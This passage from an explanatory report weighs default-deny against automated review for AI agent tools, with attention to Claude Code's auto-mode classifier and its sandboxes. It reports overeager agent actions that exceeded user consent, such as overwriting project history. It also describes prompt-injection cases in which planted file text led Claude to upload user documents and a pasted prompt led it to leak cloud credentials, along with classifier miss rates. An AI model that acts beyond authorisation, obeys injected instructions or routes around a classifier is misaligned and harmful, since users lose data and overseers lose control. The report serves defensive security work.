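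Allowing the item costs p × L on average. Blocking it costs r + v × d, plus p × (1 − q) × L for the harmful items that the review misses. Subtracting that last term from p × L leaves p × q × L, the average loss that the review prevents.

The table applies the test to two invented tools. One is from an unfamiliar developer and sends ticket summaries to an outside service. The other looks up order statuses and comes from a supplier the company already uses. A reviewer's time costs $80 an hour.

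| | Third-party tool that sends data out | Read-only tool from an existing supplier |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of harm (p) | 1% | 0.2% |
| Share caught by review (q) | 60% | 60% |
| Loss (L) | $200,000 | $50,000 |
| **Average loss prevented** | **$1,200** | **$60** |
| Review cost (r) | $320 | $40 |
| Value forgone per day (v) | $40 | $40 |
| Days waited (d) | 5 | 5 |
| **Cost of blocking** | **$520** | **$240** |
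| Cheaper choice | Block | Allow |

In the first case, the choice depends on the size of the loss. Blocking is cheaper whenever the loss would exceed about $87,000, and the wait would have to be longer than 22 days before blocking stopped being cheaper. If the tool could see only made-up tickets, a leak might cost almost nothing and the company could let people try it.

In the second case, blocking would also be cheaper if a reviewer answered within half a day. A company with a fast review queue can therefore justify blocking far more than a company with a slow one. The $50,000 figure is based on the tool returning only the supplier's own data. If it returned text from strangers, the loss would depend on what else the agent could do after reading it.

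A poor review can reverse the result. The scanner mcp-scan caught 4 of 120 malicious servers in the test by Zhao and colleagues. If the review relied on it, q would be about 3% and the average loss prevented in the first case would fall to $67, which doesn't justify a five-day wait even if the scan is free.

The hardest input to estimate is p, since a company rarely knows how dangerous a tool is before looking at it. The company can instead calculate how high p must be for blocking to be cheaper. In the first case, blocking is cheaper if more than about one such tool in 230 would cause serious harm, and a reviewer may find it easier to judge whether the risk is above that threshold than to estimate an exact probability. Because the test uses averages, a company that couldn't survive a $200,000 loss should block more than the test suggests.

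Many companies would allow a new tool immediately and still review it that week. Since they do the review either way, blocking is better only if it prevents enough harm during the wait to justify the delay. The case for blocking is therefore stronger for servers, which can run malicious code as soon as someone installs them.

### How Claude Code's auto mode judges a call

Automated review removes the wait, because the agent can use a tool immediately and a second model judges each call. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published in March 2026, explains how this works in its coding agent. Claude Code handles each call in a fixed order:

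1. It applies any rule that allows, blocks or asks about that particular tool or command.
2. If no rule applies, it lets the agent read files and edit those in the project folder, apart from some protected ones such as its own settings.
3. It sends everything else to the second model, called the classifier. This includes shell commands, web requests and calls to outside tools.

The classifier first answers yes or no without reasoning, and it is instructed to block when in doubt. If it would block the call, it reconsiders the same material, reasoning step by step, and the second answer is final.

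The classifier receives the user's messages, the project's standing instructions and most of the agent's tool calls. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations, which could mislead it, or tool results, where prompt injections usually arrive. However, without them it can't always determine where the agent got a detail. If the agent cancels "job abc123" and the user never named that job, the classifier can't determine whether the agent looked up the ID or invented it.

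Auto mode has its own default-deny rule for destinations. According to Anthropic, the classifier trusts only the project folder and the code repositories already linked to it. It blocks actions such as writing to a team's cloud storage until the organisation lists that storage as trusted.

Anthropic measured two kinds of error, with and without the second stage.

| | Harmless calls blocked | Real overeager actions missed | Synthetic data leaks missed |
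|---|---|---|---|
| Number tested | 10,000 | 52 | 1,000 |
| First stage only | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage nearly eliminates needless blocks, but it more than doubles the number of missed "overeager" actions, in which the agent tried to help but went beyond what the user had authorised. With only 52 examples, the true miss rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%.

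In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented to it. For example, a user asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), and the classifier treated this as permission to overwrite the project's history. People can also misread a request, but the person who wrote it knows what it meant. Anthropic says auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully checks every action.

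Anthropic reports that in outside red-team tests, the classifier missed 12% of Apollo Research's attacks before improvements and 7% after. It also reports that none of Trajectory Labs' 720 prompt injection attempts succeeded against Claude models using auto mode.

When the classifier blocks a call, the agent usually looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and Claude Code asks the user. If the user approves the action, auto mode resumes. If no user is present, the action doesn't run but the agent keeps working, according to Anthropic's documentation. In the original design, Claude Code ended the run at that point, which protected better against an agent that keeps trying other routes.

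### Auto mode's spread during 2026

Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* introduced auto mode as a research preview for the Team plan and still recommended using it in isolated environments. On 14 August 2026, auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans, while Enterprise customers still had to opt in. In October, Anthropic announced it would extend the default to most Claude apps on those three plans.

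Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* now lists auto mode as the built-in starting mode for interactive sessions in a terminal or the VS Code editor, since version 2.1.283. *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) confirms that this applies on every plan. It also notes that a project's own settings can't turn auto mode on, so a downloaded project can't loosen the user's permissions that way. Administrators can disable auto mode for their organisation.

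Claude Code moved from default-ask to automated review in under a year. The tester study Anthropic cited in support covered single commands, so it doesn't show that a classifier can replace reviewing a new supplier. With postmark-mcp, for instance, the classifier would have received only an ordinary call to send an email the user had requested.

### What a sandbox contains, and what breaks inside it

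A sandbox limits the damage an agent can do by restricting which files and network connections a program can reach, without judging the agent's actions. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes a sandbox for Claude Code that lets commands read files and write inside the project folder but denies network access by default. Users who ran it saw 84% fewer permission prompts, because the agent could work freely inside those limits.

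Anthropic built Cowork for people who can't be expected to judge shell commands. Cowork runs its code in a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own files. The code can reach only the folders the user has shared, and the user's passwords stay outside the virtual machine. A destructive command could still ruin every file in a shared folder.

Limits on file and network access work even when the request comes from the user. In an internal exercise in February 2026, somebody tricked an employee into pasting in a malicious prompt, and Claude sent cloud credentials to an outside address in 24 of 25 attempts. A check based on the user's intentions would not have caught this, because the user had supplied the instruction. Anthropic concluded that only such limits would have stopped the attack.

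A sandbox's network allowlist can be too broad. Cowork needed access to Anthropic's own service to work. An outside researcher showed that hidden instructions in a file could make Claude upload the user's documents to an attacker's account on that service. The sandbox allowed the upload, as designed, because the destination was on the list. Anthropic now rejects requests that don't carry the session's own credentials, and says an allowlist entry grants access to every function the destination offers. Website operators found that approving a script host has the same effect.

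Sandboxes also stop legitimate work. Of the 290 reports that Zhong and colleagues studied, 41 involved a sandbox that didn't suit the task. Some blocked software tests, and others blocked builds or access to graphics processors. The host then offers to run the failed command again without protection, and after enough of these offers, some users switch the sandbox off.

Anthropic ran into other problems with Cowork. At first the whole agent ran inside the virtual machine, so Cowork was unusable if the machine failed to start. Anthropic moved the agent outside and kept only the execution of its code in the virtual machine. Companies' security software also couldn't monitor activity inside the virtual machine. Administrators can export the logs afterwards, but these are less useful than live monitoring during an attack.

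The most important exception to isolation for new tools is that Cowork runs local MCP servers outside its virtual machine. When they ran inside it, they were harder to audit, broke when the virtual machine was updated and couldn't reach databases on the user's computer. Anthropic treats them like any other user-installed software and leaves administrators to decide which ones to enable. A company that relies on Cowork's sandbox still needs an allowlist for these servers.

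Another approach is to let the agent change files but make the changes reversible. Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a file system that keeps an agent's changes separate from the real files until the user accepts them. It also shows the agent what each command changed, so the agent can undo its mistakes. In eight of 11 tasks with hidden destructive effects, agents noticed and corrected the damage. In the other three, the user could still reject the changes. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as usual and needed fewer answers from the user.

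Undo can't help once an agent has read a password, so YoloFS asks before the agent opens sensitive files. Undo also can't recall an email or restore a ticket that the agent deleted on the vendor's server.

### The case for strict default-deny

Blocking stops new software before it runs, which checks on individual calls can't do. Prompts can also come too late to stop it from running. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, researchers reported three flaws in Claude Code that let a downloaded project run commands before the user had said whether they trusted the folder. Anthropic fixed them by making Claude Code wait for the user's answer before reading the project's settings.

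Harm from an approved tool can also be hard to find afterwards. If planted text leads an agent to send data out through a permitted service, the log shows only a successful, authorised request. Saltzer and Schroeder warned about this kind of mistake that goes unnoticed.

The benefit of blocking depends on a good review and on people accepting the block. Suppose an employee gets around it with probability u, for instance by using a personal account. When that happens, the company pays for the review but gains no protection, though it also loses nothing by waiting. Blocking is therefore worthwhile only if (1 − u) × (p × q × L − v × d) > r. For the third-party tool above, this holds until u reaches about 68%. That is fairly reassuring, but it assumes that a leak from a personal account costs no more than one from a company account. It may well cost more, because the company can't see the logs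 or revoke the access.

A company that spends its whole security budget on reviewing connectors could also still lose data to the first convincing support ticket.

### The case for a looser default

Most new tools are presumably harmless, so most of the effort under a strict default goes to tools that would never have caused trouble. People also have to decide what an agent will need before work starts. Zhong and colleagues found that fixed policies contributed to 130 of their 290 reports, some by allowing too much and others by blocking so much that users bypassed them. They concluded that rules set entirely in advance don't suit agents, whose needs change from task to task.

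A looser default can also increase output. According to Anthropic, Team and Enterprise customers who adopted auto mode produce about 25% more proposed code changes than other customers. Garner Health made auto mode the default for all 550 of its employees and no longer depends on manually maintained lists of approved commands. At Gusto, a payroll software company, the classifier blocks something in about one session in ten.

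These results come from a vendor promoting its product. The customers chose auto mode themselves, so they may already have been more productive, and more code changes don't necessarily mean more finished work. Coding also suits a loose default unusually well because developers can usually restore an earlier version of a file, while the support company can't take back a message it has sent to a customer.

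A company also can't assume that better models have lowered the product of p and L. Anthropic says it now routinely gives Claude enough access to take down an internal Anthropic service, which it would have refused to do a year earlier. It argues that failures have become less likely, which lowers p, while the damage one could do has grown, which raises L.

### What security agencies and OWASP advise

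*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026) recommends using lists of approved tools and trusted registries for outside components, according to TechInformed. Six cyber security agencies from the United States, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published this joint guidance on 1 May 2026 (CISA, 2026).

In a passage reproduced on a forum under the title *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, the agencies also tell organisations never to give agents broad or unrestricted access and to use them only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. TinyFish quotes another passage that prioritises "resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains". Plenty of companies already use agents for more than low-risk tasks, such as reading and answering customers' complaints, which involves handling sensitive data.

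In July, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) repeated that agents should have only the permissions their tasks need and that people should approve high-impact actions. GovTech Review's *ASD urges care in the adoption of agentic AI for cyber defence* also lists checking third-party tools before deployment and giving agents more autonomy only as confidence in them grows.

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software security risks, released a list for agents in December 2025. It highlighted tool misuse and abuse of an agent's identity and privileges (OWASP, 2025). A summary by OpenClawAI says OWASP's advice on suppliers includes allowing only listed connections and requiring signed descriptions of components.

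This advice supports default-deny for admitting new tools, but it doesn't require a person to approve every call. Asking people only about high-impact actions also fits the evidence that they stop paying attention after dozens of prompts. The closest equivalent from NIST, the US government's standards body, is its 2015 guide to program allowlisting, which recommends the method most strongly for high-risk computers. By that reasoning, an agent with access to customers' records should get a stricter default than one that only formats spreadsheets.

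### How the defaults combine

A company can use different defaults for different decisions. The support company could deny new tools at admission, use a classifier to review most calls to approved ones, and reserve approval prompts for the few actions customers would notice. The table follows five calls through such a system.

| The agent's call | What the host does |
|---|---|
| Search tickets, which an administrator has approved and allowed by rule | Runs it at once |
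| Create a ticket that also emails the customer | Asks the employee |
| Run a script that the agent has just written | Sends it to the classifier; if the script runs, the sandbox limits its files and network access |
| Merge tickets, using a tool that arrived in yesterday's update | Refuses and notifies the administrator |
| Delete a ticket, which an administrator has blocked | Refuses |

The fixed rules have to run before the classifier, so that a classifier mistake can't admit a tool that nobody has reviewed. Claude Code works this way, and Anthropic states that its blocking rules apply in every mode, even the one that skips permission prompts. According to Anthropic's documentation, if an organisation sets a connector's tool to "ask", the call goes straight to the user without reaching the classifier, provided the setting reaches that session.

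Users can add temporary limits by telling the agent, for example, not to push (upload) code changes until they have reviewed the work. The classifier treats such an instruction as a reason to block the action. But it finds the instruction by rereading the conversation each time, and the instruction can disappear when Claude Code shortens a long conversation. Anthropic recommends a fixed rule for any limit that must stay in force.

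Multiplying the error rates of two checks gives their combined error rate only if the checks fail independently and face the same kind of threat. Under those conditions, if the admission review misses 40% of harmful items and the classifier misses 17% of harmful actions, only about 7% should get past both. But Anthropic measured the 17% on overeager agents, not on malicious suppliers, and a server like postmark-mcp could get past both checks every time.

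Quarantine can reduce the cost of waiting for a review. Anthropic advises companies to first try any connector from outside its directory on fake data, in an environment where a malicious tool could do little damage. If the employee in the first worked case got half the tool's value from such a trial, the five-day wait would cost $100 instead of $200. The trial would also give the reviewer a record of what the tool did. It has to use a separate account as well as fake tickets, or the tool could still reach the real ones.

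Jobs that run overnight need a stricter combination because nobody is there to answer prompts. Claude Code's "dontAsk" mode runs approved tools and simple reads, and refuses nearly everything else that would cause a prompt. If the support company's agent sorts tickets at night in this mode, it can search them and add labels that an administrator has approved. When a ticket needs an email to the customer, the agent's call to send it fails, and an employee has to send it in the morning.
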